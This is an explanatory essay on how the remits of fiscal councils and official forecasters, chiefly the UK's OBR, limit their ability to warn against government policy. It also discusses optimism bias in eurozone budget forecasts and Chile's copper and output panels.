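# Can official forecasters and evaluators warn against the policies that define their remit?

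## What a remit controls, and what independence means

Governments run public bodies that check the government's own work. Some forecast the economy and the public finances, some examine whether a budget keeps within the limits ministers set for themselves, and a few now test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The best documented are the fiscal councils, also known as independent fiscal institutions. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), the manual to the International Monetary Fund's register of such bodies, defines a fiscal council as a permanent agency that publicly assesses a government's fiscal policies, plans and performance, independently of party influence. Each council has a remit, meaning the tasks, assumptions and limits that a law, a charter or a minister sets for it. The government whose plans the council examines usually writes the remit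 or drafts the law that contains it. Whether the council can warn that a policy is failing depends on this remit as well as on the honesty of its staff.

For example, the British government's stated policy is to raise fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, in line with inflation, but year after year governments do not do it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster since 2010, must still count the revenue from the promised rise in its central forecast. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, explained why in *Oral evidence* (2026), given on 25 February to the Treasury Committee, the members of parliament who scrutinise the Treasury, the UK finance ministry. He said the OBR is "a conditional forecaster", meaning that it works out what follows if the government keeps to its announced policy. A bank or think tank that disbelieves the promise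 can forecast less revenue. The OBR can only publish a second scenario alongside the first, as it came to do for fuel duty after the committee advised it to. No one has falsified anything, and everyone involved knows that the promise is doubtful, but the official borrowing figure is still lower than a candid forecaster would make it.

### The channels of control

Imposing assumptions is one of six ways a government can shape what an official body finds. The others are choosing the question, appointing and dismissing people, setting the budget, controlling access to information, and deciding whether the body may publish.

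Governments can openly control which questions a body examines. In Aruba, according to Alonso and colleagues, the Financial Supervision Board gives its opinion on a draft budget if the finance minister requires one, although it may also advise unasked. UK law forbids the OBR to examine alternatives to government policy. A government can also influence what a body examines without any legal rule. Robert Chote, the OBR's chair for its first ten years, told the Treasury Committee that in each forecasting round Treasury officials held a meeting to present papers on measures under consideration and how these would help the economy. He did not think that any paper in those ten years had reported that a past policy was working out badly. Reviewing old measures would have taken a great deal of work for a small change in an uncertain forecast. Hughes recalled that after 2022, when the OBR explained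 more openly how it judged effects on growth, proposals presented as good for growth "overwhelmed" it, though most would have changed output by far less than 0.1% of GDP. Own-initiative work, which a body may begin without a request, competes for the same staff who assess these proposals.

Even a body outside the executive can be required to use the government's assumptions. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office serves the legislature, but its statute requires it to adopt the government's fiscal forecasts, policy settings and economic assumptions for the coming five years. It makes its own projections only for later years. The Dutch government, by contrast, must use its planning bureau's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, as Laura van Geest, a former head of the bureau (the CPB), explained in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 19 May.

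Appointment rules also vary. In the Bahamas, the finance minister appoints all five members of the Fiscal Responsibility Council and picks the chair, and the Governor-General can remove a member on the minister's advice for reasons listed in the law. In Austria, the federal government names six members of the Fiscal Advisory Council, the business chambers name three and the chamber of labour names three, all for six-year terms. Three more members, who have no vote, represent local and provincial government. The UK chancellor, the finance minister, appoints the three people who run the OBR, but the MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto both appointments and dismissals. George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, included that veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body", as the committee recalled in *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

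Funding is a less visible means of control. The Treasury sets the OBR's budget, and in February the committee's chair asked what would stop a hostile government from slashing it. Hughes answered that his successor could complain to the committee, which could draw attention to the complaint. Neither could reverse the cut. He and Chote both said that the OBR had had enough money in their time, and Chote thought that the Treasury would make things harder for itself by underfunding it. In Austria the central bank supplies the council's staff support and covers its administrative costs. *Public advocates, private advisors*, a study of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, treats full funding by the appointing authority as a sign of government control, but also cites the argument that public money spares an advisory body from seeking funds from private donors with a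 stake in its advice. *Securing independence in global health oversight*, which deals with international oversight committees, calls for secure funding that does not depend on any particular outcome of the work, a test that applies to both public and private money.

Access to information matters most to a small body that depends on larger ones. In Chote's time, the OBR's forecast drew on the equivalent of about 125 full-time staff in the tax authority, the welfare ministry and elsewhere. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 entitles the OBR to obtain, at any reasonable time, the government information it reasonably needs and explanations from the officials who hold it. In the Bahamas, the ministry has thirty days to answer a written request from the fiscal council. Chote told the Treasury Committee that councils which only check a government's forecast face more friction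 over information than the OBR does, because the OBR produces the official forecast and talks privately with ministers while they prepare the budget. He said fiscal councils abroad complained most often about information and money.

The last channel is publication. A body with a publication right, the legal power to release its findings without anyone's permission, may still be underfunded or asked the wrong questions, but its findings reach the public. The US science council's charter allows it to offer unsolicited advice only with government approval. British chancellors could likewise long decide whether to publish the Treasury's own forecasts. A Labour government began publishing them in 1947, Rab Butler stopped in 1951, Selwyn Lloyd started again and Reginald Maudling stopped again (Chote, 2024, *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?*). Publication has been continuous only since 1968.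 Politicians disliked the embarrassment of being wrong, but Alec Cairncross, then head of the Government Economic Service, gave another reason in 1969. He argued that a published forecast becomes a plan because it implies that the government is content with the future it describes, and critics can then attack the government for what it has failed to do as well as for what it has done.

### Independence in law and in practice

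The IMF manual distinguishes two kinds of independence. A council is legally independent if a law or treaty guarantees it against political interference. It is operationally independent if its analysis reflects its expertise and politicians don't interfere in practice, which can happen without any guarantee. A guarantee that politicians ignore is harder to detect from a database, and Alonso and colleagues state that theirs records formal arrangements, not how closely they are followed.

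Their entry for the Bahamas shows how wide the gap can be. It records that the council has a legal framework for independence, safeguards on its budget and the right to select its staff. But according to the description underneath, the council needs the minister's approval to hire experts on contract, the finance ministry supplies its secretariat, and it presents its annual budget to the minister. The law requires the council to produce at least three reports a year and post them on its website the day it delivers them, but the entry has "No" under publication of reports. The present law dates only from 2023, which may explain part of this.

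In the companion study *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern worldwide. While 39% of councils have a mandate to cost government measures, only about 10% include cost estimates or an analysis of debt sustainability in their reports. They attribute such differences to capacity as well as operational independence, so the shortfall is not evidence of political pressure alone.

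Even a strong legal guarantee covers only the acts that its drafters thought of. The Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a new chair of the OBR after Hughes resigned on 1 December 2025, and the MPs did not consent to Jonathan Haskel's appointment until July 2026. Parliament's power to veto a nominee does not let it fill a vacancy, so a delay can matter even when it is not hostile. There is also no statute that prevents ministers from blaming the forecaster. Van Geest, who led an official review of the OBR, told the MPs that people called it independent and impartial in private, while the press tended to present it as the body that left ministers no room for manoeuvre. By September 2026 the committee thought the blame serious enough to ask policymakers to stop, in an announcement headlined *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026).

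*A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* lists what an outsider can look at to judge practical independence, namely who appoints the experts, who selects the issue, what part the users of the advice play in producing it, and how those users communicate with the experts during the work. It adds that transparency makes the judgement easier but is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. The list omits the most telling evidence, which is what happened to a body after it delivered unwelcome news.

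### Four strengths of warning

A warning, for present purposes, is a public finding that a policy is likely to miss its aim or cause harm. Suppose that a government has promised to balance its budget in five years and that its official forecasters doubt it. They could warn at four strengths:

1. Reporting a bad number: "In year five the budget will be 20 billion short."
2. Forecasting a missed target: "The government promised balance, and on present policy it will not achieve it."
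3. Comparing with an alternative: "A different tax plan would cut the shortfall to 5 billion."
4. Recommending a change: "The government should adopt the other plan."

A remit can let an institution publish an unfavourable forecast and report that a target will be missed, but forbid it to compare policies or recommend one. The OBR, for example, must publish its borrowing forecast and judge whether the government is on course to meet its own targets, but it may not go further. Chote said ministers then decide whether to change the policy, change the target or live with the discrepancy. The US Congressional Budget Office may also compare policies. Its former director Douglas Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee in May that it analyses what alternative policies might produce but never recommends one. Austria's council makes written recommendations to public authorities. The Dutch split the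 work between two institutions. In van Geest's example, the spending ceiling is 200 and the government is heading for 202. The CPB only reports the overshoot, and a separate body, the State Council, judges whether it is acceptable.

The scale measures how explicit a warning is, not how much effect it has. Since 2021 the OBR has published a traffic-light assessment of the public finances, mostly amber and red, and Hughes never saw a journalist or an MP pay attention to it. But small changes in a single bare forecast number have driven British budget decisions, because recent chancellors left themselves very little margin against rules they treated as pass or fail.

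However, the minister also controls the target. The Treasury prepares the charter that contains the UK's fiscal rules, and according to Hughes, the average rule of the last ten years lasted 1.8 years. A government can also keep a miss out of the forecast through the assumptions it requires forecasters to use. If they have to count a fuel duty rise that will never happen, their central forecast may show the target being met, and they cannot then use their legal power to report a miss.

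### What existing councils may do

Chote gave the committee a count of the world's fiscal councils by function. The table shows it alongside the IMF's figures. Numbers in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Function or power | Chote to the Treasury Committee, of about 55 | Alonso and colleagues, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares forecasts | 18 | 31% (17) |
| Assesses forecasts | – | 81% (44) |
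| Monitors fiscal rules | 44 | 78% (42) |
| Makes policy recommendations | 42 | 74% (40) |
| Costs measures | – | 39% (21) |
| Produces forecasts that bind the government | 2 | "only a handful" |
| Can stall the budget process | 1 | – |

The two columns agree closely, but Chote was himself citing the IMF's database, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. His figures are for the end of 2025, and the published study's are for the end of 2024. Jamaica's commission, which started work in January 2025, would explain the extra council.

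About three in four fiscal councils may recommend a change of policy, and Britain is in the minority in forbidding it. But most councils don't produce their own forecast, so they have to argue from the government's figures. Fewer than half have a mandate to cost measures, which a serious comparison of alternatives requires. Hardly any can compel a government to do anything. The OBR's forecast is official but not binding, and a chancellor may reject it and explain why.

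Few of these bodies make forecasts, and even fewer make official ones. The Treasury Committee counts only two other national bodies that produce their government's official fiscal forecast: Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and the CPB. The CPB may not belong on that list, because van Geest says the Dutch government takes its economic forecast and then makes its own projection for the budget.

### Why a government would create a critic

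Chote explains fiscal councils as a response to governments' tendency to borrow more on average than they should and to spend the proceeds of temporary booms as if they were permanent. Ministers who promise restraint have trouble convincing lenders if they also approve the forecasts showing that they will keep their promise. Before 2010, British chancellors signed off the Treasury's forecasts. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says in its explainer *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* that those forecasts were consistently over-optimistic. Independent central banks had apparently succeeded in taking interest rates out of politics, and economists hoped fiscal councils could do something similar for budgets.

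Lenders may charge a government less interest if they believe the official forecast. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, a submission from the think tank Resolution Foundation, cite evidence that fiscal councils lower government borrowing costs, and apply academic estimates to the UK's current debt to infer a cash saving. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Countries that set up councils may already be growing more careful with money, which would lower their borrowing costs even without a council.

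Voters are the other audience, because a chancellor who quotes an outside forecaster is harder to accuse of inventing the figures. The Conservatives promised to create the OBR in their 2010 manifesto, after a run of over-optimistic deficit forecasts under Gordon Brown. But when Chote consulted two former Treasury officials before applying for the chair, one told him to stay away, saying the new body was probably a ruse to let the chancellor dodge responsibility for a misguided strategy.

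A government may also want to limit its successors. An act of Parliament sets out the OBR's existence and powers, so later chancellors inherit a forecaster they did not choose and no minister can abolish it alone. This is a loose constraint, since a government with a parliamentary majority can pass another act.

Of these motives, the wish for credibility gives the council some protection. Lenders have little reason to trust a council that the government visibly controls, so interfering with it destroys part of the credibility the government wanted. How much this deters a minister depends on how damaging the bad news would be. A minister facing an election or a run on the currency may decide that the news would do more harm than the loss of trust.

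## Finance-ministry forecasts in the eurozone and the expert panels of Chile

In most countries the finance ministry forecasts the results of its own budget. Ministers have a motive to approve optimistic forecasts, because if growth is expected to be strong and the deficit to shrink, there is little need to raise taxes or cut spending this year. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the outcomes. Twenty-six are European, mainly because members of the European Union must report budget forecasts to Brussels. The others are Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States.

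To measure bias, researchers subtract the outcome from the forecast. Suppose a government forecasts a deficit of 1% of GDP, or a budget balance of −1, and then runs a deficit of 3%. The error is −1 − (−3) = +2, which is positive because the forecast was too optimistic. One such error may be bad luck, but if the average over many years and countries is positive, the forecasts have an optimism bias. Frankel and Schreger (2013) applied this measure to the 24 countries with at least ten years of data in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*.

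| Average forecast minus outcome | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 33 countries, percentage points (Frankel) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 33 countries, % of GDP (Frankel) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 24 countries, % of GDP (Frankel and Schreger) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| Budget balance, the 17 European countries among them, % of GDP (Frankel and Schreger) | 0.52 | 1.29 | 2.4 |

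The average error grows with the forecast horizon. Greater uncertainty alone should not cause this, because honest errors would be larger in the third year than in the first but would still roughly cancel out. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. At three years, American and British forecasts were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about as much as the two countries' average deficits, so both governments kept forecasting an end to deficits that continued. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa erred towards pessimism, but politics may still have influenced their forecasts. Canada, for example, had a balanced-budget target to protect and may have wanted a margin of safety.

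The bias is worse in booms. Frankel and Schreger found that, among the European countries, each 1% of output above trend was associated with a budget forecast that was too optimistic by 0.6% of GDP one year ahead, 1.4% two years ahead and 1.9% three years ahead. They calculated the trend using later data that forecasters did not have at the time, but they report that the results generally hold when they use recent growth instead. Frankel also found excess optimism in slumps, since official forecasters expected slumps to be temporary but booms to last. Each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP.

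None of this shows that officials knowingly published false numbers. Budget forecasts usually assume that the government will carry out its plans, so a correctly calculated forecast will look too optimistic if parliament later weakens the spending cuts. Frankel acknowledges this possibility, and adds that some governments may prefer an ambitious goal to an unbiased forecast. But whether the forecast relied on unrealistic growth or unrealistic spending cuts, the public got no warning from it that the deficit was likely to persist.

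### A deficit limit met on paper

Politicians and economists often propose rules to prevent excessive deficits. The EU's Stability and Growth Pact, adopted in 1997, limits each member's deficit to 3% of GDP, and eurozone members that break the limit risk sanctions. Members also submit yearly programmes with forecasts for at least three years ahead. A government in trouble can therefore satisfy its examiners for a while by forecasting that its deficit will soon be back under the limit.

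Frankel found that countries subject to the pact made budget forecasts about 0.9% of GDP more optimistic than those of other countries at the two-year horizon. At one and three years, the estimated difference was too uncertain to rely on. He concluded that leaders were meeting the target by adjusting their forecasts rather than their policies, and that they did so mostly in booms. The evidence about booms is weak because his regressions include a boom term for the pact countries but not for the others, so they may partly reflect a tendency among all governments to be more optimistic in booms. When Frankel and Schreger included both terms, booms had no reliably larger effect inside the eurozone than outside it.

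The difference appeared when a eurozone government's latest deficit already exceeded the limit of 3% of GDP. Forecasts for the following year were then over 1.7% of GDP more optimistic than those of non-euro governments with deficits that large. At two years the gap was over 2%, with weaker statistical support. The regressions could not cleanly separate the effect of being close to the limit from that of having a large deficit in general. The more telling evidence is that before the financial crisis, eurozone governments forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead only once, although actual deficits showed no similar tendency to stay below 3%.

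Suppose a country has a deficit of 3.6% of GDP. If growth is a realistic 1%, the deficit will still be 3.6% next year, in breach of the 3% limit. The ministry instead assumes growth of 3%. By Frankel's estimate, two extra points of growth improve the balance by about 1% of GDP, so the ministry forecasts a deficit of 2.6% and ministers need not cut anything. Growth then turns out to be 1% and the deficit 3.6%. The error in the forecast budget balance is −2.6 − (−3.6) = +1.0 percentage point of GDP. The ministry blames the weak economy and again forecasts 3% growth for the following year.

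Greece did much the same on a larger scale. According to Frankel and Schreger's *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016), the Greek government in 2000 forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP in one year, a deficit below 1% in two years and a surplus in three. The actual deficit was between 4% and 5%. The government responded by again forecasting steady improvement, and kept doing so every year for a decade.

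Frankel also found that in the five years before countries joined the euro, their budget forecasts were not biased, though their growth forecasts were. A false budget forecast would have gained them nothing, because the EU based admission on their actual deficits, or at least on the reported ones (Greek deficit statistics were unreliable). This supports the idea that governments distort forecasts when they are judged on them.

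In their 2016 paper, Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with average private forecasts made within two months of them, taken from Consensus Economics' monthly survey. The private forecasts did not bunch below 3% as the official ones did. Two years ahead, the official budget forecasts were more optimistic by an average of 0.48% of GDP. The comparison uses no data on outcomes, so the crisis of 2008, which almost nobody foresaw, cannot have produced this gap. The gap also predicted errors in the official two-year forecasts. When it was larger by 1% of GDP, the official forecast later proved too optimistic by roughly an extra 1%.

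But much of the gap may exist because private forecasters are free to disbelieve a minister's promises. Official growth forecasts exceeded private ones by only 0.14 percentage points at two years. By the rule of thumb that a point of growth improves the budget balance by half a percent of GDP, this explains about 0.07 of the 0.48-point gap. The estimate is rough because the growth sample covers 23 countries and the budget sample covers 10. It still suggests that most of the excess optimism was in the revenue and spending figures, where ministries include the savings they have promised to make.

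Frankel and Schreger's 2013 paper used a European Commission database to identify countries where an independent fiscal institution published its own forecast of the budget balance. Among eurozone governments already above the 3% limit, those with such an institution had a smaller bias in their own forecasts, by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. No EU government was then legally bound to adopt an outside forecast of its budget balance, so if the institutions reduced the bias, they did it by giving the public a second forecast.

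The estimate rests on limited data. It covers 15 countries, and the database describes each institution as it stood in about 2010, so Frankel and Schreger had to assume that each had done the same work since it was founded. One term in the two-year figure is a large effect in the opposite direction, which they could not explain. They also found less bias in countries with a strong budget rule in national law, but they tested rules and institutions in separate regressions, so the results cannot show which mattered if the same careful countries had both.

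### Chile's two panels

Chile took only part of the forecast away from the ministry. Its government depends heavily on copper income, and copper prices swing widely. In 2000 it adopted a rule for the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy and the copper price were at their normal levels. It put the rule into law in 2006. According to Frankel, the government first sets a target for the structural balance. In the middle of each year, one expert panel estimates how far output is from its long-run trend, and another estimates the normal medium-term price of copper, defined as a ten-year trend. Officials then calculate how much of the year's revenue is temporary.

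Suppose the copper panel puts the normal price at 2 dollars a pound and the market price is 3. The revenue from the extra dollar counts as temporary, and the government has to save it. If the market price falls to 1.50, the government may run a deficit larger than its target by the amount of revenue lost to the 50-cent shortfall. The same applies to output, so a recession allows a larger deficit and a boom requires a smaller one or a surplus. Ministers still choose the target, the taxes and the spending. But they cannot declare a boom permanent or attribute a deficit to passing bad times, because the panels have already decided how much of each is temporary.

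The panels' remit covers two technical numbers, and its strength is that the government must use them. The panels do not forecast missed targets or compare policies, so they rank very low on the scale of warnings in the first section.

Copper prices rose strongly between 2003 and 2008, and Chile saved most of the windfall. By 2007 the government was a net creditor. It came under intense pressure to spend the money, and its refusal helped push its poll ratings very low. When recession came in 2009, the government spent freely out of its savings, and within a year the president and her finance minister were more popular than any Chilean officials since the return of democracy some twenty years earlier. A less stubborn government might have given way in 2008, and Frankel credits individual leaders as well as the rule.

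Frankel's evidence on forecasts is less persuasive than this history. Chile's official growth forecasts were too low by 0.8 percentage points on average one year ahead, and its budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 1.4% of GDP. He attributes this record to the institutions introduced in 2000. But the budget average covers 1977 to 2009, and roughly two-thirds of those years came before the reform, more than a decade of them under military rule. Chile's forecasts were already pessimistic before the panels existed, so the panels cannot be the original cause.

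The later comparison with private forecasters weakens the case further. In the data that Frankel and Schreger assembled for 2016, Chile's one-year budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 0.86% of GDP on average, and private forecasts by 0.94%. The most likely reason is that high copper prices surprised everyone. The official growth forecasts had become slightly too optimistic, by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the private ones. The panels do not set next year's growth or budget forecast, so these errors do not test them directly. A better test would be whether the panels judged trend output and the copper price correctly.

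The remaining evidence is Chile's surpluses. Chile saved during the boom while the United States, Britain and most of the eurozone did not, and the panels made it harder for its ministers to call the windfall permanent. Frankel suggested that other countries could go further and protect panel members from dismissal, as they protect central bank governors. Chile has since also set up a fiscal council, one of 35 that Curtice and colleagues compare across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

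### Outside forecasters with inside information

If national ministries are biased, an international body could do the forecasting instead. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, tested how well that would work, using deficit forecasts for 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007 from national governments, the European Commission and the OECD. For each year they had four rounds of forecasts, from the spring of the year before to the autumn of the year itself. The international bodies' errors also followed the electoral calendar of the countries they were forecasting, even though these bodies had no elections to win.

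Merola and Pérez explain this with a small model. An outside agency's forecast can go wrong through technical error (ε), through ignorance of things that only the government knows (ν), and through political bias that it takes over from the government (θ). The agency has two options:

- It can work from public information alone. Its error is then ν + ε, with no political bias, but it may miss a great deal about tax receipts and planned measures.
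- It can stay close to the government's forecast. This reduces ν, but the agency cannot tell which parts of the forecast reflect real knowledge and which reflect wishful thinking, so its error now includes some of θ.

The second option is better whenever the benefit of the government's knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias. Institutional pressures also favour it. The international bodies have few specialists for each country, their member governments can see and discuss forecasts before publication, and staff have to justify any departure from the national figures. Merola and Pérez (2012) put the result more bluntly in an earlier draft of *Fiscal forecast errors*, concluding that governments had forecast no worse than international organisations.

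Their data show the shared errors but not how the bias spread from one forecaster to another. The Commission and a finance ministry could also make similar mistakes because they use similar methods. Still, the model gives a good reason to care about access to information, since an agency that can see the tax receipts and draft measures has less need to trust the minister's totals. For that reason, Merola and Pérez suggest that national fiscal institutions might do better than international ones.

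According to the model, private forecasters should be even more tempted than the Commission to follow the government, because they have less inside information. But they forecast deficits above 3% when governments would not. A forecaster with no official relationship to protect can apparently predict such deficits from public information alone, although the private forecasters in the 2016 study were still too optimistic on average.

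### Do watchdogs make the difference?

As with borrowing costs, all the comparisons between countries with and without watchdogs could mislead, because careful governments may be the ones that set up watchdogs, and their forecasts would then have been better anyway. Frankel and Schreger make this point about their own result, and they cannot rule it out with their data. The cleanest test would be to impose watchdogs on governments that did not want them.

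After the debt crisis, EU law and the Fiscal Compact, a treaty in force since 2013, required member states to involve independent bodies in their budget forecasts. By the time of the 2015 budgets, all but three of the eurozone countries that the Commission reviewed had an independent body that either produced the economic forecast or endorsed the ministry's. Selection is less of a worry here because even reluctant governments now had watchdogs. But nearly all the countries got one at about the same time, which left researchers few eurozone countries without one to compare them with.

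*Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2020) examined growth forecasts from 2013 to 2018 and found that the earlier optimism had given way to pessimism. The forecasts were too low, relied too heavily on recent growth and made poor use of available information. The Commission's forecasts had the same faults. Watchdogs may have made ministries more cautious, but forecasters could also have been slow to notice the recovery. EU output rose from 2.9% below its capacity in 2013 to 0.8% above it in 2018, and forecasters had just lived through a long slump.

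Other studies disagree about what fiscal councils achieve, partly because they measure different things. Cronin and McQuinn summarise several of them. Debrun and Kinda (2017) found less bias in both economic and budget forecasts in countries with a fiscal council. Jankovics and Sherwood (2017), writing as Commission staff, found that councils had reduced optimism in growth forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate. Both can be true because a forecaster who is two points too high one year and two points too low the next is wrong each time but has no bias on average. They also warned that the recovery alone could have removed the optimism. Beetsma and colleagues (2019) used the IMF's register of councils and found no meaningful effect on errors in growth forecasts, which remained too high in good times and too low in bad ones. Reuter (2019) studied compliance with budget rules rather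 than forecasts, and found that between 1995 and 2015 EU countries kept to their rules better if an independent body monitored and enforced them.

Correcting the growth forecast may also leave other forecasts too optimistic. Cronin and McQuinn (2023), in *Government debt forecast errors and the net expenditure rule in EU countries*, found that forecasts of government debt in 26 member states were too optimistic between 2012 and 2019, a period that overlaps with the years when growth forecasts were too pessimistic. Faster growth lowers debt relative to GDP, so ministries that underestimate growth should, other things being equal, overestimate the debt ratio. If they underestimated it instead, the error presumably came from their plans for taxes, spending or borrowing.

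There is somewhat better evidence that national institutions matter most where the temptation to forecast optimistically is greatest. Cronin and McInerney (2024), in *Institutional Quality and Official Budgetary Forecast Performance in EU Member States*, studied medium-term budgetary frameworks, the national arrangements for planning budgets several years ahead, in 24 EU countries from 2008 to 2019. They estimated the effect separately for more and less optimistic forecasts and found that the frameworks offset undue optimism, especially where forecasts were most optimistic. This agrees with Frankel and Schreger's result for governments above the deficit limit. But a framework includes much more than a watchdog, and careful countries may well have built the better frameworks.

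Curtice and colleagues make the largest claim for fiscal councils, inferring a saving of £37–55 billion a year on UK government interest. They cite Afonso and Jalles (2019), Caselli and colleagues (2022) and Acalin and colleagues (2025) for an average fall in borrowing costs of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points where an independent institution monitors effective fiscal rules. They then multiply this fall by the whole of the UK's gross government debt, a little over £3 trillion.

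The percentages are for rules and a watchdog together, so the calculation does not show what the UK would lose by abolishing the OBR and keeping the rules. It also applies the lower rate to all the debt at once. A government pays a new rate only on bonds it sells after the rate changes, so a saving or loss of this size would take years to build up as older bonds matured. Finally, the figure is an international average. Lenders already had a long record by which to judge the British government before 2010, so an official forecaster may have given them less new information than it would in a country whose accounts they had reason to doubt.

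## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility: forecasting on stated policy

The eurozone studies could not fully separate optimistic forecasting from broken promises, because the same ministries made both. In 2010 Britain gave the official forecast to the new OBR and left tax and spending to ministers, so a chancellor could no longer remove a projected deficit by approving a higher growth forecast. But the OBR must base its forecast on the government's stated policy, so the forecast will be unrealistic if the policy is.

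### What the law allows

Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the OBR's main duty is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. At least twice each financial year, it must forecast the economy and the public finances, and judge whether the government is likely to meet its main fiscal target. At least once a year, it must assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. It must publish all these reports and lay them before Parliament, so ministers have no power to suppress them.

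Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does this work, provided that it is objective, transparent and impartial. The section's most important limit on warnings is that the OBR must have regard to any relevant government policy, but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". If a chancellor plans to cut income tax by 2p in the pound, the OBR can estimate the lost revenue and the larger deficit, but not what would happen if the chancellor cut the tax by 1p or cut a different tax. It also cannot check the cost of an opposition party's manifesto. The OBR explains in *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies* that this would need a change in the law, and that a Treasury review in 2015 recommended against one.

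The OBR can "have regard to" a policy without believing in it. The Treasury writes more detailed instructions, which the House of Commons approves. The current version, HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), requires the OBR to base its forecasts on all government decisions. The government explains its policies to the OBR so that the OBR can work "without assumptions or interpretations of government policy". The OBR should not comment on whether a policy is good. The chancellor decides when the OBR forecasts and how far ahead, but the forecasts must cover at least five years.

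The Act does, however, forbid the Treasury from using the Charter to dictate the OBR's methods. The OBR chooses its own models, makes its own judgements about growth and tax receipts, decides what goes into its reports and may start research on its own initiative. A chancellor can therefore decide what the OBR assumes about the schools budget in five years' time, but not what it assumes about productivity. Chote told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that he had wanted the Treasury to know that no part of the public finances was too boring for the OBR to examine, and that he would devote three pages to "anything dodgy" officials tried in an obscure corner.

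### From first draft to publication

The forecast for the Budget of 28 October 2026 took just over three months. According to the foreword to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR gave the incoming chancellor, John Healey, its view of the economy and the public finances on 20 July. It then used this assessment as the first draft of its baseline, the forecast before any new Budget measures. The government announced the date of the Budget on 31 July, almost thirteen weeks ahead. An agreement between the OBR and the departments requires at least ten weeks' notice.

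Over the summer the OBR forecast incomes, spending, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, and asked departments to update their tax and spending forecasts using these figures. If the OBR expects higher inflation, for example, welfare officials forecast a larger bill for benefits that rise with prices. The OBR discussed the results with officials, questioned changes in their methods and looked at the latest tax and spending data. It completed its baseline economic forecast on 8 September, using financial and energy prices averaged over the ten working days to 19 August.

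The OBR then adds the effects of new policies to the baseline. Under the Charter, the government produces a costing for each policy, an estimate of its direct effect on the public finances. The OBR must state whether it agrees, disagrees or has had too little time or information to judge. It also decides whether the policies will affect the wider economy enough to change its forecast. Finally, it compares the result with the government's targets. The main target, the fiscal mandate, requires a surplus on the current budget in 2029–30, so revenue must exceed day-to-day spending and the government can borrow only to invest.

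In October, the OBR cut its forecast of growth in 2027 from 1.6% to 1.0%. Healey told Parliament that his margin against the main target had fallen from £24bn to £15bn (Cyprus Mail, *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households*, 2026). The OBR found that he was still on course to meet the target, but its own summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), called the margin small relative to the risks around the forecast. Because the forecast showed the target being met, the OBR could only add this warning as a caveat to a favourable verdict.

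### Fuel duty

Fuel duty shows how much of such a margin can depend on a doubtful promise. In January 2024, Hughes told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that governments had frozen the duty every year since 2010 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). The OBR's five-year forecast still included the promised rises, which improved the budget balance in the final year by £6bn. The government's margin against its debt target that year was £13bn, so nearly half of it depended on those rises.

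A temporary cut causes a similar problem. In 2022 the government took 5p a litre off fuel duty, intending the cut to last twelve months. According to Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), ministers have extended it ever since. Keir Starmer's government planned to add 3p back in September 2026, then postponed this until the end of December. Healey's first Budget extended the cut until at least July. Each extension lowers forecast revenue only for the months it covers, because the OBR must assume that the cut will then end as promised. A chancellor can therefore keep extending a temporary cut for many years without the cost ever appearing in the forecast for the later year used to judge whether the government meets its target.

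The OBR publishes a scenario in which fuel duty stays frozen instead of rising as promised. This looks very much like an analysis of an alternative policy, which raises the question of whether the law allows it. It probably does, because the Act also requires the OBR to explain the main risks to its forecasts, and a promise that governments usually break is one of those risks. The OBR uses the scenario to estimate what will happen if ministers behave as before, without judging whether they should.

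### Departmental spending

Much more money is at stake in departmental spending, the budgets that the Treasury sets for services such as health, education and transport. The government periodically holds a spending review, which divides the money between departments for the next few years. Beyond that period, the Treasury may give the OBR only totals. A chancellor who needs a better forecast can plan low totals for the later years without saying which hospitals or schools will get less.

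Suppose that the government spends £500bn a year on public services and plans to increase this by 1% a year. Past experience suggests that an increase of 2.5% a year is more likely. The amounts, in billions of pounds, would be:

| Year | Planned spending | Likely spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1 | 505 | 513 | 8 |
| 2 | 510 | 525 | 15 |
| 3 | 515 | 538 | 23 |
| 4 | 520 | 552 | 32 |

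The difference looks small in the first year, but by the fourth it is about £32bn. If a forecast on stated policy shows the government meeting a target for that year by £15bn, the government would miss it by about £17bn on likely spending. The OBR might be right about growth, interest rates and every tax, and still show the government meeting its target when it is more likely to miss.

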